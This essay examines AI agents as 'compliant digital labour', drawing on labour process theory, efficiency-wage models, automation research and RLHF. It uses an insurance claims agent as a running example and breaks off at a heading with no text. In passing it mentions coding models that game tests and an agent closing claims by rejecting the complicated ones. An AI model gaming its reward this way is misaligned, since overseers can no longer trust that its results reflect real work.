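# AI as labour: political economy on compliant digital work, worker resistance and who controls aligned models

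## What labour, ownership and alignment mean in this argument

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly sell them as a way of getting work done. Many political economists, who study how property and power shape what an economy produces and who gains from it, say the owners of these systems want "compliant digital labour", meaning work by AI systems that follow orders and cannot quit, bargain or strike. The claim joins two subjects that developed separately. Labour process theory, which Karl Marx founded and the American writer Harry Braverman revived in the 1970s, is the study of how employers control work and how workers respond. AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system act on intended goals or values, and much of the dispute is about whose goals or values those should be.

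Suppose an insurance company has more household claims than it can handle. It can hire ten clerks to read the claims, check them against the policies and write to the customers. Or it can rent an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and pay the supplier by the amount of text the program reads and writes. Although a manager will probably compare the two on cost per claim, the company buys something different in each case, and labour theory starts from that difference.

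### Hired time and the work it yields

The clerks sell labour power, which Marx defined in *Capital Volume One* as the sum of the mental and physical capabilities a person uses whenever he produces something useful. He distinguished it from labour, the work actually done, and compared the difference to that between the capacity to digest and digestion itself. The clerk sells this capacity for a fixed period, such as a month, because selling it once and for all would mean selling himself and becoming a slave. The insurer uses it only after the sale, over the course of the month.

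Harry Braverman argues in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that an employer can calculate in advance what a building, a machine or a ton of material will add to the cost of each unit, but can't do the same for a month of a clerk's time, because the employer has bought "an undefined quality and quantity". How many claims the clerk settles, and how well, depends on her state of mind, her past, the conditions in the office, the equipment and the supervision. This uncertainty is called the indeterminacy of labour. Braverman repeats a finding by management consultants that a cross section of office employees produced at only 55 per cent of their potential. Consultants who sell cost-cutting have a reason to find slack, so the figure is poor evidence of how much clerks could have produced, though decent evidence of how their managers saw them.

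The same looseness makes people worth hiring. Braverman contrasts human workers with animals, and one of his examples is an army engineer in Munich who got caterpillars to make lace. The engineer spread an edible paste on a stone, drew a pattern on it in olive oil, and let the caterpillars eat and spin their way upwards, avoiding the oil. He didn't have to motivate them, but he couldn't have asked them to do anything else. A clerk can deal with a claim that no one foresaw, but she can also decide to put it off because the working day is nearly over. The rented agent falls somewhere between the caterpillars and the clerk. It comes with a price list, like a machine, but it takes instructions in ordinary language and may carry them out well or badly.

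Early industrial employers tried to avoid the problem by buying finished work. Braverman describes how they handed out materials to households or subcontractors and paid by the piece for textiles, nails, watches and other goods. Paying a supplier for each claim processed has some of the same appeal. Employers who hired people by the day or the month had to manage them, and most of labour process theory concerns how they did so.

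### How employers get the work done

Marx, in *Economic Works of Karl Marx 1861-1864*, described two ways capital takes control of work. Under formal subsumption, the work stays the same and only the relation between the people changes. A peasant who farmed for himself becomes a day labourer for a farmer, but ploughs as before. Under real subsumption, the employer rebuilds the work itself with machinery, divided tasks and applied science. Giladi (2024), in *The Emergence of Marx's Concept of Subsumption*, summarises the first process as turning people into wage-labourers and the second as changing their labour. An insurer that buys a small firm of claims assessors and leaves their methods alone has formally subsumed their work. The subsumption becomes real once the insurer puts every claim through software that sorts it, prices it and sets a time for it.

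Braverman's account of the rebuilt workplace centres on the separation of conception from execution. One person can carry out another's idea, whereas a spider cannot delegate its web to another spider. Braverman argued that managers systematically exploit this human ability by keeping the planning for themselves and leaving workers to carry it out. In the claims office, a few specialists at headquarters write the rules for what counts as storm damage, and each clerk applies them to one type of claim all day. Such clerks need less training, cost less and are easier to replace.

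Qin and Cheon (2026), in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, a survey of the theory for designers of computer systems, report that critics thought Braverman portrayed workers as too passive and idealised the old crafts. New technology creates a need for new skills while it breaks up old ones, so not every machine deskills workers. Much depends on how an employer uses it. Qin and Cheon cite research by Holm and Lorenz in which AI reduced workers' autonomy at every skill level when it gave them orders.

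The economist Richard Edwards brought workers' response back into the analysis. In *Contested Terrain* he distinguished three forms of control, which roughly succeeded one another as firms grew and workers resisted. Simple control is the personal authority of a boss, such as a head of claims who has favourites and sacks people when in a bad mood. Technical control builds the orders into equipment, such as an assembly line or a screen that counts a clerk's keystrokes and shows her the next claim as soon as she closes the last one. Bureaucratic control works through written job descriptions, grades, formal warnings and the prospect of promotion, so that the clerk obeys company policy and risks her career if she doesn't.

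Heckscher (1980), in *Book Review — Contested Terrain*, found Edwards's history persuasive. He noted that Edwards considered Taylorism, the attempt to plan a worker's every movement in advance, one of management's less successful experiments, whereas Braverman had treated it as the key to the whole century. Heckscher was less convinced by Edwards's forecast that workers who win a little say over their jobs will then demand more. Edwards offered no evidence for it, and large companies seemed to him to be getting better at granting limited autonomy without giving up any real authority.

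The sociologist Michael Burawoy studied control that workers half welcome. In the machine shop he described in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), workers played a game they called "making out", in which they tried to beat the piece-rate quota. They played for the bonus, for standing among their workmates and for the satisfaction of winning, so nobody had to drive them. Qin and Cheon see the same mechanism in the badges and rankings of delivery and ride-hailing apps, and a league table of claims closed per week would work the same way for clerks. By playing, the clerks accept the rules, including who wrote them and who keeps the proceeds. Marx made a similar point a century earlier when he wrote that a free worker's sense of being free makes him a much better worker than a slave. Later critics faulted Burawoy for neglecting gender, which also shapes what people consent to at work.

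### What workers can withhold

Workers resist control with whatever leverage they have. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished two kinds in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000). Structural power comes from workers' place in production, where stopping work is costly to the employer. If the ten clerks are the only people who can release payments, a week's absence leaves customers waiting for money to deal with wet carpets, and they complain to the insurer. Associational power comes from organising together, as in a union that can negotiate a contract, enforce it and support members through a strike.

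A group can have either structural or associational power without the other. In Braverman's account of the American car industry around 1970, workers had structural power both with and without a union's help. At General Motors' plant in Lordstown, Ohio, where the line gave each worker 36 seconds per car, a strike broke out in January 1972 over a speed-up the previous autumn. Elsewhere workers quit, which didn't take a union to organise. Ford's plant at Wixom, near Detroit, had to hire 4,800 people in a year to keep a workforce of 5,000. Quitting and absenteeism steadied only when unemployment rose in 1971, which suggests that this sort of leverage depends largely on other jobs being available. A rented agent affects structural power most directly, because a stoppage costs the insurer less if it can send the clerks' claims to the agent. The clerks could use associational power to counter this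 by winning a union contract that limits such use.

### How a company shapes what a model does

No one can offer the agent a promotion or threaten it with the sack. Its supplier shapes its behaviour mainly in advance, by training.

A language model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, its weights. In a first stage of training, a company adjusts them until the program is good at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. At that point the program continues text and does little else. Given an angry letter about a burst pipe, it may well produce a second angry letter. The best-known method for turning it into something that answers the letter is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and in its standard form it goes like this:

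1. Data workers, people whom the company pays to write, label, rate or filter training material, write good answers to a range of requests. The company trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and data workers rank them from best to worst.
3. The company uses the rankings to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The scores have to predict the raters' choices.
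4. The language model answers a great many new requests, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm shifts the weights towards the kind of answer that scores well.

The third step usually rests on a simple formula. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

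Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points raises the chance to about 88 per cent. In the fourth step, the company normally subtracts a penalty for straying too far from the model produced in step one. Without this penalty, the model tends to find strange answers that the reward model scores highly but no human being would like.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, applied the method at OpenAI with about forty contractors. Raters preferred the answers of the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion weights, to those of a model more than a hundred times its size that lacked this training. They state explicitly that the training captured the preferences of the contractors, of the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and of the customers whose requests supplied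 much of the material. Companies have since added other kinds of training, such as programming tasks where a test, rather than a human rater, can check the answer.

Ranking thousands of answers conveys a company's wishes only indirectly, so AI companies also put those wishes in writing. OpenAI calls its document a Model Spec and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Companies can also use such a text in training. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) describes a method in which a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it, and the company trains the model on the rewritten versions. A model then also does much of the rating, using the principles to choose between answers. The documents also rank the sources of instructions. OpenAI's puts the company's own rules first, then those of a business that builds on the model, then the requests of the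 person typing.

The business gives its instructions through a system prompt, which is text that comes before every conversation and is usually hidden from the person typing. The insurer might use it to tell the agent to write politely, approve repairs up to a fixed sum and pass to a human anything involving an injury. A system prompt does not change the model's weights, and the insurer can rewrite it in an afternoon. The model follows such prompts only as far as the supplier has trained it to, and the supplier may also have trained it to refuse some of them.

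### Who gives the instructions, and for whose benefit

Several parties therefore influence what the agent does with a claim. The model owner, which may be an ordinary company or have an unusual legal form, holds the weights and decides how to train the model and on what terms to offer it. The computers that run the model often belong to a separate cloud company, which can refuse or cut off service. The business customer, here the insurer, writes the system prompt and chooses which files and payments the agent can access. The end user, a householder with a burst pipe, can make requests within the limits the others set.

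One company can have more than one of these roles. Google, for example, trains models and runs them in its own data centres. Some model owners publish their models' weights. An insurer that downloads one of these models and runs it on its own machines can retrain it as well as instruct it.

The workers affected are the clerks the insurer did not hire, the clerks it kept on to check the agent's letters, and the data workers who ranked the answers. None of these positions gives them a say in the agent's instructions, so they have to get one through law, contract or pressure.

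Because so many parties are involved, calling a model "aligned" is not very informative unless one specifies with whom. The economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish two problems in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022). Direct alignment concerns whether an AI system accomplishes its operator's goals. Social alignment concerns the system's effects on larger groups or society, including any harm that the operator's goals cause other people.

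Suppose the insurer's system prompt tells the agent never to mention the customer's right to appeal when it rejects a claim. An agent that omits this from every letter is perfectly aligned in the direct sense, and some householders lose money they were owed. Ten clerks given the same order would follow it less reliably. One would forget, and another would mention the appeal on the telephone because she thought the order was wrong. This indeterminacy of labour frustrates the insurer but helps the householder. A model owner could deliberately produce a similar result by training its model to refuse instructions that work against the end user, but the decision is the owner's, and wanting the insurer's business gives it a reason not to.

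Korinek and Balwit argue that failures of direct alignment call for better engineering, which is in the operator's interest. Failures of social alignment usually come from a conflict between the operator's goals and other people's, so better engineering may only help the operator get its way. For these failures they look to governance, through norms that bind developers and operators and new norms for the AI systems themselves. Deciding what those norms should require is hard because people's interests differ. The clerks and the householder would rather be without the agent, but it may make insurance cheaper for policyholders who never make a claim.

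## Why employers would want labour that cannot refuse

One argument that owners want compliant digital labour is that it would save them the cost of discipline. An insurer that hires a clerk for a month can't fully observe the clerk's effort, so it spends money on supervisors, software that counts keystrokes, and wages high enough to make the job worth keeping. An AI agent has no rent to pay, no other job to go to and no union, so an insurer that replaces clerks with agents saves these costs along with the basic wage. The switch could be profitable even if the agents settled no more claims per hour than the clerks did. Marxists have made versions of this argument since the 1860s, but two mainstream economists stated it most exactly while trying to explain unemployment.

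### The price of effort nobody can see

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, asked why wages don't fall until everyone who wants a job has one. They argued that employers who can't watch workers all the time need them to fear losing their jobs. A clerk who could find an identical job the morning after being sacked would lose nothing by slacking off. Each firm therefore tries to pay more than the going rate. Once every firm does so, none pays more than the others, but firms hire fewer people at the higher wage, and the resulting unemployment makes the clerk fear being sacked because she may not find another job quickly.

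The lowest wage at which people choose to work rather than shirk follows from what they call the no-shirking condition:

$$w \ge e + \bar{w} + \frac{e}{q}\left(\frac{b}{u} + r\right)$$

- $w$ is the wage.
- $e$ is the cost of effort to the worker, in money: what she would give up each year to be allowed to idle.
- $\bar{w}$ is her income when out of work, such as unemployment benefit.
- $q$ is the rate at which the employer catches shirkers. A value of 5 a year means that a shirker lasts about ten weeks on average.
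- $b$ is the rate at which people lose or leave jobs for other reasons, such as moving house.
- $u$ is the unemployment rate.
- $r$ is the rate at which workers discount the future, so a high value means they care mostly about the present.

A clerk who shirks gains $e$ a year but runs a risk $q$ of losing her job. She works only if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, so the job must be worth at least $e/q$ more to her than unemployment. The bracket converts this lump sum into yearly pay. When unemployment is low, she would soon find another job, so the employer has to pay more each year to make this one worth keeping.

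Suppose that $e = 10$ and $\bar{w} = 5$, both in thousands of dollars a year, with $q = 5$, $b = 0.15$ and $r = 0.05$. At 5 per cent unemployment, the insurer must pay the worker 10 + 5 + 2 × 3.05, or 21.1. If it could observe her effort immediately, it could pay 15, which would cover her effort and the benefit she gives up by working. The insurer pays the remaining 6.1, or 29 per cent of her wage, only so that she has something to lose if it fires her.

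The insurer could instead spend the money on monitoring software. Software that catches shirkers four times as fast would bring the wage down to about 16.5, so the insurer would gain from installing it at any price below 4.6 per clerk. Shapiro and Stiglitz also considered asking workers for a deposit, which they would forfeit if caught shirking. But few workers have the savings, and an employer would be tempted to accuse honest ones and keep the money. Pay that rises with seniority also tempts employers to cheat, because they gain by sacking people just before the higher-paid years begin. The economists Akerlof and Katz found that, in a variety of simplified cases, a firm loses less by paying a premium than by tolerating shirking early in a worker's contract.

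The numbers are only an illustration, and the model leaves out several reasons not to shirk. Its workers are identical, so being sacked doesn't damage a worker's reputation. Shapiro and Stiglitz accepted that moving costs, lost skills and a damaged reputation also deter shirking, and they expected the threat of unemployment to matter most in lower-paid manual jobs. Nobody in the model works hard out of pride or for the respect of workmates, as Burawoy's machinists did.

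### What an agent takes off the bill

An agent has no effort to be compensated for and no benefit to fall back on, so every term on the right-hand side of the condition drops out. The insurer instead pays the supplier a price, which has to cover chips and electricity and beyond that depends on how much competition the supplier faces. A supplier with no serious rival could charge just under 21.1 for a clerk's worth of work. The money that used to keep the clerk honest would then go to the model owner, and the insurer would save next to nothing. The supplier can also refuse in ways the agent can't, by raising its price or withdrawing the model. Employers and model owners are often different companies and want different things from this sale, though the argument is usually made about "owners" in general.

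Employers would still be uncertain about the work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) distinguish the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, from the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time. They note that the first popular uses of AI were ones where a person can check the output in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. Checking whether an agent was right to reject an insurance claim takes longer, because somebody has to read the policy and look at the photographs. If nobody does, the insurer saves money this year but may face many justified complaints the next.

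Catalini and colleagues predict from a theoretical model that competition will push firms to skip checking agents' work. This points to a weakness in the case for compliant labour, because the insurer no longer has to motivate anyone but still has to check the work. If checking costs 4 for each clerk replaced, an agent has to cost less than 17.1 to be worth renting. An agent can also disregard its instructions altogether, though for different reasons than a bored clerk would.

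### What job losses do to the people who keep their jobs

If unemployment in the example rises from 5 to 10 per cent and nothing else changes, the lowest wage that keeps the clerk working falls from 21.1 to 18.1. If she lost her job, she could now expect to be out of work for about 39 weeks instead of 18, so the insurer can pay her 14 per cent less and still count on her effort. If AI agents caused the extra unemployment, employers would have this power even over people whose own jobs no agent could do.

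Horning (2023), in *‘AI’ and the quest to redefine workers’ autonomy*, calls AI systems a "standing reserve army of would-be scabs", because they do a worse job than the staff but cost less. He adds that managers can use a system's output as a benchmark for the staff they keep. The threat of replacement by AI adds little against a single clerk, whom the insurer in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model can already replace from among the unemployed, but it would matter more against ten clerks who stopped work together.

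Employers gain as a group when unemployment makes workers more obedient, but a single employer has little reason to bring this about. No one insurer can change the unemployment rate of the whole economy. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that a firm ignores how its hiring affects other firms, which have to pay more when the pool of unemployed shrinks. Likewise, an insurer that lays off ten clerks makes every other firm's workforce slightly more obedient and gets almost none of the benefit. Automation could therefore make discipline cheaper across the economy even if no employer automated for that reason. A writer who claims that employers did so has to show some way in which they act together.

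Cheap labour also makes machines less attractive. An agent that costs 20 a year is cheaper than a clerk paid 21.1 but more expensive than the same clerk paid 18.1. Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, finds in Marx the argument that displaced workers form a poor and insecure workforce, which weakens the incentive to buy costlier machines. On Liu's reading, this is one reason Marx thought mass technological unemployment unlikely under capitalism, whereas the earlier economist David Ricardo took the threat seriously. This effect holds only while the machine's price stays the same, and Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of automating measurable work to keep falling fast.

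### Machines as weapons

Marx called machinery "the most powerful weapon for suppressing strikes". He thought one could write a history of the inventions made since 1830 solely to arm capital against working-class revolt. In a manual of 1832, the mathematician Charles Babbage advised manufacturers to divide work into steps, so that they could buy exactly the skill each step needed and stop paying an expert's wage for the easy parts. Once the steps are separate, a supervisor also knows what each one should cost. Meredith Whittaker, whom Horning cites, argues that Babbage's ideas about disciplining workers are inseparable from the calculating engines he tried to build. His advice on buying skill is still a way to cut costs, but an employer who followed it only for that reason could also gain control over workers.

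Two later cases come closer to showing that employers chose a machine for the power it gave them over workers. *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli 2025) reports Andreas Malm's history of British cotton mills, in which steam displaced water power because it let owners build near towns and run their mills by the clock. It also quotes Søren Mau, who says that steam was neither cheaper nor more productive. But Mau attributes steam's victory to competition between firms as well as conflict with workers, since water power suited neither. Mill owners who couldn't agree with their neighbours about a shared river would have had reason to buy a steam engine even if their workers had been docile.

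In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble studied the automation of machine tools in the United States after the Second World War. Engineers had two ways to automate a lathe or a milling machine. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated. With numerical control, programmers in an office calculated the movements and sent instructions to the shop floor. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control largely because it took the planning of the work away from machinists, and that industry neglected record-playback although it was simpler and suited many jobs. The numerically controlled machines still needed experienced people beside them to prevent expensive mistakes. Noble's critics can point out that the US Air Force paid for much of the development and wanted complicated aircraft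 parts that no machinist could easily cut by hand.

Pasquinelli wants a general theory of why automation takes one form rather than another, and he builds it from four older kinds of theory. Standpoint theories explain machines as a response to workers' resistance. In labour theories, which he traces to Adam Smith and Babbage, inventors copy an existing division of labour. Metric theories emphasise measurement, such as the need for better clocks to time work more exactly. In value theories, capital selects whichever techniques raise profit, and how they work inside matters little.

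In Pasquinelli's combined version, these become stages of one process. Managers divide the work, which lets them measure it. The measurements provide the idea for a machine, which the owner adopts if it pays. Workers' resistance affects every stage because it changes what labour costs and what managers can measure. In the claims office, managers would sort claims by type, time how long each type takes, and then hand the most predictable ones to software. Pasquinelli considers AI models a new step, which he calls the automation of automation itself. They learn patterns of work from enormous collections of text and images, so engineers no longer have to study each job separately.

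Much of this is persuasive as a description of how a job becomes ready for automation, but it is weaker as a claim about motive. Pasquinelli suggests, following the philosopher Antonio Negri, that AI is aimed at neutralising the hopes of global protest movements and knowledge workers, but he offers no evidence that the people who funded or built it had that aim. He also claims, more modestly, that employers automate where resistance is strong and labour is expensive. These conditions usually occur together, since resistance helps make labour expensive.

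### Automating the jobs that pay too well

In economics, a rent is pay above the least a person would accept. The clerk's extra 6.1 is a rent, and so is whatever a union or a licensing rule adds to a wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that firms tend to start by automating jobs that pay rents, because they save the most there. If an agent costs 17 a year, the insurer gains 4.1 by replacing a clerk who earns 21.1. But the clerk could have done the same work for 15 and been no worse off than on benefit, so the economy now uses a more expensive way to settle claims.

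They looked for this pattern in American data from 1980 to 2016, dividing workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and place of birth. For each group they estimated the share of its tasks that machines had taken over. They based this on the industries the group worked in, its share of the routine jobs there, and the fall in labour's share of each industry's income that robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery could explain. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale had lost 15 to 20 per cent of their tasks. After they allowed for education, sex and how different industries fared, losing an extra ten percentage points of tasks was associated with a fall of about 20 per cent in a group's average wage relative to other groups.

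Some of that fall would have happened without rents, because firms needed fewer of these workers. To separate the two effects, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared workers within each group. The lowest paid presumably earn no rent, so the fall in their wages reflects lower demand alone. For every extra ten percentage points of tasks lost, wages fell by about 16 per cent near the bottom of a group and by 25 to 30 per cent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. With fuller controls, the difference implies that the lost jobs had paid about 37 per cent more than the workers' alternatives.

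Acemoglu and Restrepo then checked which jobs people had left. High pay may include a rent, or it may only make up for danger or night shifts, in which case replacing the workers wastes nothing. Resignations help to tell the two apart, since people seldom quit a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere. Exposed groups had moved from jobs with few resignations to jobs with more, which suggests that they had lost rents. Estimates of the lost rent ranged from 19 to 45 per cent across the measures, and Acemoglu and Restrepo settled on 35.

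They conclude that automation explains 52 per cent of the growth in wage inequality between groups since 1980, and that lost rents account for about a fifth of this. They also conclude that lost rents cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of automation's productivity gains. This second result is less secure. In the simplest version of their model, the net gain from each unit of work that passes to machines is

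$$m\pi - (m - 1)$$

where $m$ is pay in the automated tasks relative to the group's average and $\pi$ is the firm's proportional saving. With $m = 1.35$ and $\pi = 0.30$ the gain is 0.405 and the loss 0.35, so 86 per cent of the benefit disappears. But the saving of 30 per cent comes from earlier work on industrial robots, and they apply it to every industry for want of anything better. At 26 per cent automation would have achieved nothing, while at 40 per cent about a third of the gain would survive. The evidence that people lost well-paid jobs doesn't depend on this number to anything like the same degree.

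Acemoglu and Restrepo first circulated the study in 2024, and its data end years before anyone could rent an AI agent. They also assume that firms automated only routine tasks. Liu cites research by Hui and colleagues, who found that generative AI displaced online freelancers and lowered their incomes. This is evidence that AI replaced workers, but hardly evidence that firms used it to cut rents, because freelancers compete job by job and have no union to break. An equivalent study of agents would compare jobs that agents can do about equally well, to see whether firms first automate those where workers earn the most above what they could get elsewhere.

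### Selling labour

Some AI companies now describe their product as labour. Salesforce, which makes software for sales and customer service, spent 2025 promoting its agents as "digital labor". Mechanize, a start-up that builds practice environments for training agents, used total wages to estimate its potential market in its April 2025 launch announcement, giving figures of about $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide. Artisan, which sells an AI sales agent, began a billboard campaign in late 2024 with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". On one poster, it promised that its agents wouldn't complain about work-life balance.

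Of these, only the Artisan poster advertises obedience itself. Mechanize's figure is what people currently earn from working, and a company selling a merely cheaper service would quote it too. Advertisements are better evidence of what sellers think will catch a buyer's eye than of why anyone buys, and Artisan's billboards were plainly meant to annoy people.

Catalini and colleagues use "software-as-labor" to describe suppliers charging for a result instead of for the use of a program. They advise investors to value these suppliers by their ability to insure and guarantee what their agents do. An insurance company that bought claims handling this way would be buying work as early industrial employers did, by the finished piece. If the supplier pays for every wrongly settled claim, the insurance company can stop worrying about how the agent spends its time.

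### Cost or control

A sceptic could accept nearly all of this and still say that the insurer just wants cheaper claims. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, firms only compare the wage with the price of the machine, and workers lose their rents without anyone intending it. Horning holds that buyers care less about what a system produces than about how it disempowers people, but even his own example fits the sceptic's reading, since the copywriters he mentions lost their work when companies accepted worse writing because it cost less.

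The two motives are hard to separate partly because control saves money. If the clerks are likely to strike once in ten years, at a cost to the insurer of 30 per clerk, the risk adds 3 a year to the cost of employing each one. A clerk at 21.1 then costs 24.1 in total, which is more than an agent at 23. Anyone who ignored the strike risk would think the insurer was paying extra for obedience, when it was choosing the cheaper option. Control is a separate motive only where an employer pays more for it than the employer could expect to save.

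One way to test whether an employer is replacing workers to save money is to let them match the machine's price and see whether the employer keeps them. The test works better where output is easy to count and check, as in data entry paid by the record. If workers there offered to match the agent's full cost, including the cost of checking its output, and the employer still replaced them, saving money would be a poor explanation. In many jobs, though, the test would mislead. Shapiro and Stiglitz observe that people without work would gladly take a job for less than the going wage but can't credibly promise not to shirk once they have it, so cost alone might lead an insurer to turn down a clerk's offer to work for 17.

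Researchers could also compare offices with the same pay and the same kinds of claim but different histories of industrial action, to see whether managers introduce AI agents sooner where staff have recently voted to strike. They could look at which system managers choose when two cost the same and perform equally well, but one drafts a decision for the clerk to change and the other makes the decision and leaves her to send the letter. The machine tools Noble studied are the nearest historical equivalent, but they were not equally capable, because only numerical control could readily make the parts the Air Force wanted.

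## Whether aligning a model resembles disciplining a worker

Some critics conclude that alignment is a form of labour control. Employers needed foremen, piece rates and the threat of dismissal to get work out of the hours they paid for. On this view, model owners get the same result by training models to be obedient.

Most published criticism stops a little short of that. Zajko, in *Autocompleting inequality* (2025), examined the documents AI developers publish about their training and concluded that commercial imperatives are the most important values driving alignment. The computer scientist Jessica Dai, in *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023), wrote that alignment work often turns into "product development in disguise". She compared training on human feedback to the focus groups companies use to learn which version of a product people prefer.

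Both arguments are about selling products, and someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday isn't buying labour. The arguments therefore support the stronger claim only where the product does an employee's job, as the claims agent does. In that case, whether the model sells depends largely on whether it does what the insurer tells it. In *The Hypocrisy of “AI Alignment” Talk*, Mawhorter (2025) objects on behalf of the machines instead. He would welcome AI "comrades" but not AI "servants/slaves", though he thinks talk of such machines arriving soon is hype.

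### From hiring to dismissal

An insurer can't see in an interview how careful a clerk will be, and it can't see this in a model either. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) treats the two cases alike, using agency theory, the branch of economics about getting someone to act for you when you can't observe everything they know or do. Just as an employer looks at an applicant's degree, an insurer can look at a model's benchmark results and the supplier's published description of it. The insurer can also test the model with hostile prompts and run ten thousand old claims through it before signing a contract, which no applicant would agree to. The model's owner has more choice still, since it can train several versions and release whichever tests best. Unlike the model, though, the clerk existed before the insurer needed her and can turn the job down.

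The scores that a reward model gives to answers are the counterpart of pay. Both go wrong when workers or models learn to meet the measure without achieving what it stands for. Kaltenpoth and Müller mention largely unsupervised project managers who deliver poor software rather than miss a deadline. Coding models rewarded for passing tests sometimes learn to pass them without solving the problem. But the learning algorithm uses the score to adjust the model's weights, and the model receives nothing it can keep. A clerk who gets a bonus has more money but is otherwise unchanged, and next month she may decide that the bonus isn't worth the effort.

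Aligning a model most resembles disciplining a worker in its use of written rules. Bureaucratic control, in Edwards's account, worked through job descriptions and company policy. A model owner's constitution or specification reads much like a staff handbook, and the insurer's system prompt is like a memo to one branch. OpenAI's document ranks instructions in a chain of command. But a clerk reads a rule and then decides whether to follow it, whereas training on a rule changes how a model responds even when the rule isn't in its input.

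The insurer can also record everything the agent reads, writes and pays out, often including the text in which it works through a claim before deciding. No employer has ever watched a clerk that closely. Somebody still has to read the records, and Catalini and colleagues expect firms to skimp on this verification.

Of the ways to discipline a worker, dismissal applies least well to a model, because it works only on someone with something to lose. The insurer can cancel its contract for the agent, and the owner can retrain or withdraw the model, but the agent loses nothing that it could have kept by working harder. The threat does work on the company that sells the agent, which would lose a customer, and that company passes the pressure on by changing the model's training.

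### No one on the other side of the bargain

Labour discipline presupposes a worker who would rather be doing something else. A clerk has rent to pay, children to collect and an opinion about how much effort her employer deserves. When the employer tightens control, she can slow down, complain or join a union, so the amount of work she does is a sort of unspoken bargain. An AI model earns no wage, can't leave and has no life outside work, and training shapes the dispositions it would bring to such a bargain. Agency theory also assumes an agent with interests of its own, and whether a model has any is disputed.

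This difference is central to *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), which argues that Constitutional AI, or training on written principles, is "not discipline" but what Michel Foucault called pastoral power, the power a priest has over people whose consciences he guides. According to the paper, the method produces a subject whose compliance can't be told apart from its identity. The step in which the model criticises its own draft is said to correspond to *exagoreusis*, the monastic practice of putting one's thoughts into words for a superior. The paper also claims that a model trained this way can't object to its constraints without violating them, which makes resistance impossible.

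The account is right that "formation" describes training better than "discipline" does, but it doesn't follow that a model can't resist. A company can instruct a model, in a written principle, to state its objections. Training also fails often enough that a model can break rules it has no objection to.

*Propaganda is all you need* (2024) treats the bias of language models as an expression of what Marx and Engels called the dominant ideology, the ideas of the ruling class that pass for common sense. It also draws on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who thought that a class rules partly by changing how other people think. On this reading, alignment changes how a model analyses a question as well as the facts it gives, which would make it more like schooling than supervision. The paper also suggests that models from the French company Mistral lean slightly to the left of GPT and Claude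 because French politics is to the left of American politics. This example fits the theory poorly, because private companies own all of these models. If the explanation is right, the models reflect national culture at least as much as class.

Alignment does involve ordinary labour discipline, but of the people who produce the data rather than of the model. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied workers who collect, sort and label data for machine learning. They found that clients fix the possible labels in advance, that platforms often give workers no way to send feedback, and that poverty makes workers dependent on clients and so obedient to instructions. A reward model trained on such workers' choices partly reflects what they thought they had to say to get paid.

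### Contracts that cannot mention everything

Economists also reached the comparison with employment through the study of contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared a badly specified reward with an incomplete contract. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), describing their argument, explains that the ideal would be a complete contingent contract, which states what each side must do in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, and a contract that tried to cover them all would be long and strange. Someone designing a reward for an AI system has the same difficulty, because the system will meet cases the designer never thought of.

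Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human porter would walk round the vase, even though his contract doesn't mention it, because he knows what his employer would want and that people are generally expected not to break things. In a dispute, a judge would treat that expectation as an implied term of the contract. Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted researchers to build AI systems that could fill gaps in a similar way.

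The claims agent could damage many things that its reward leaves out. If its supplier rewarded it in training for the number of claims it closed, it could score well by rejecting every complicated claim, since a rejection closes a claim just as a payment does. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only part of a job, a strong reward for that part draws effort away from the rest, so a flat salary may serve the employer better than a bonus. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied this lesson to the design of rewards for machines.

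An incomplete contract is very close to what labour theorists call the indeterminacy of labour, but the two traditions disagree about why the gap in the contract matters. Braverman's clerk and her employer want different things, and each tries to fill the gap to their own advantage. The robot breaks the vase because its designer left something out, not because it has opposing interests, and it would fail in the same way if the designer were a workers' cooperative. The clerk's employer can face both problems, because her contract is vague and she may also have reasons not to do what it was meant to require.

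The terms that the law implies into an employment contract also protect the employee. Her employer must provide reasonably safe equipment and can't lawfully order her to commit fraud. An AI claims agent that learned to fill the gaps in its instructions as the law would might protect the householder too. Whether the agent should also be protected depends on what AI systems are owed.

### When wages discipline a machine

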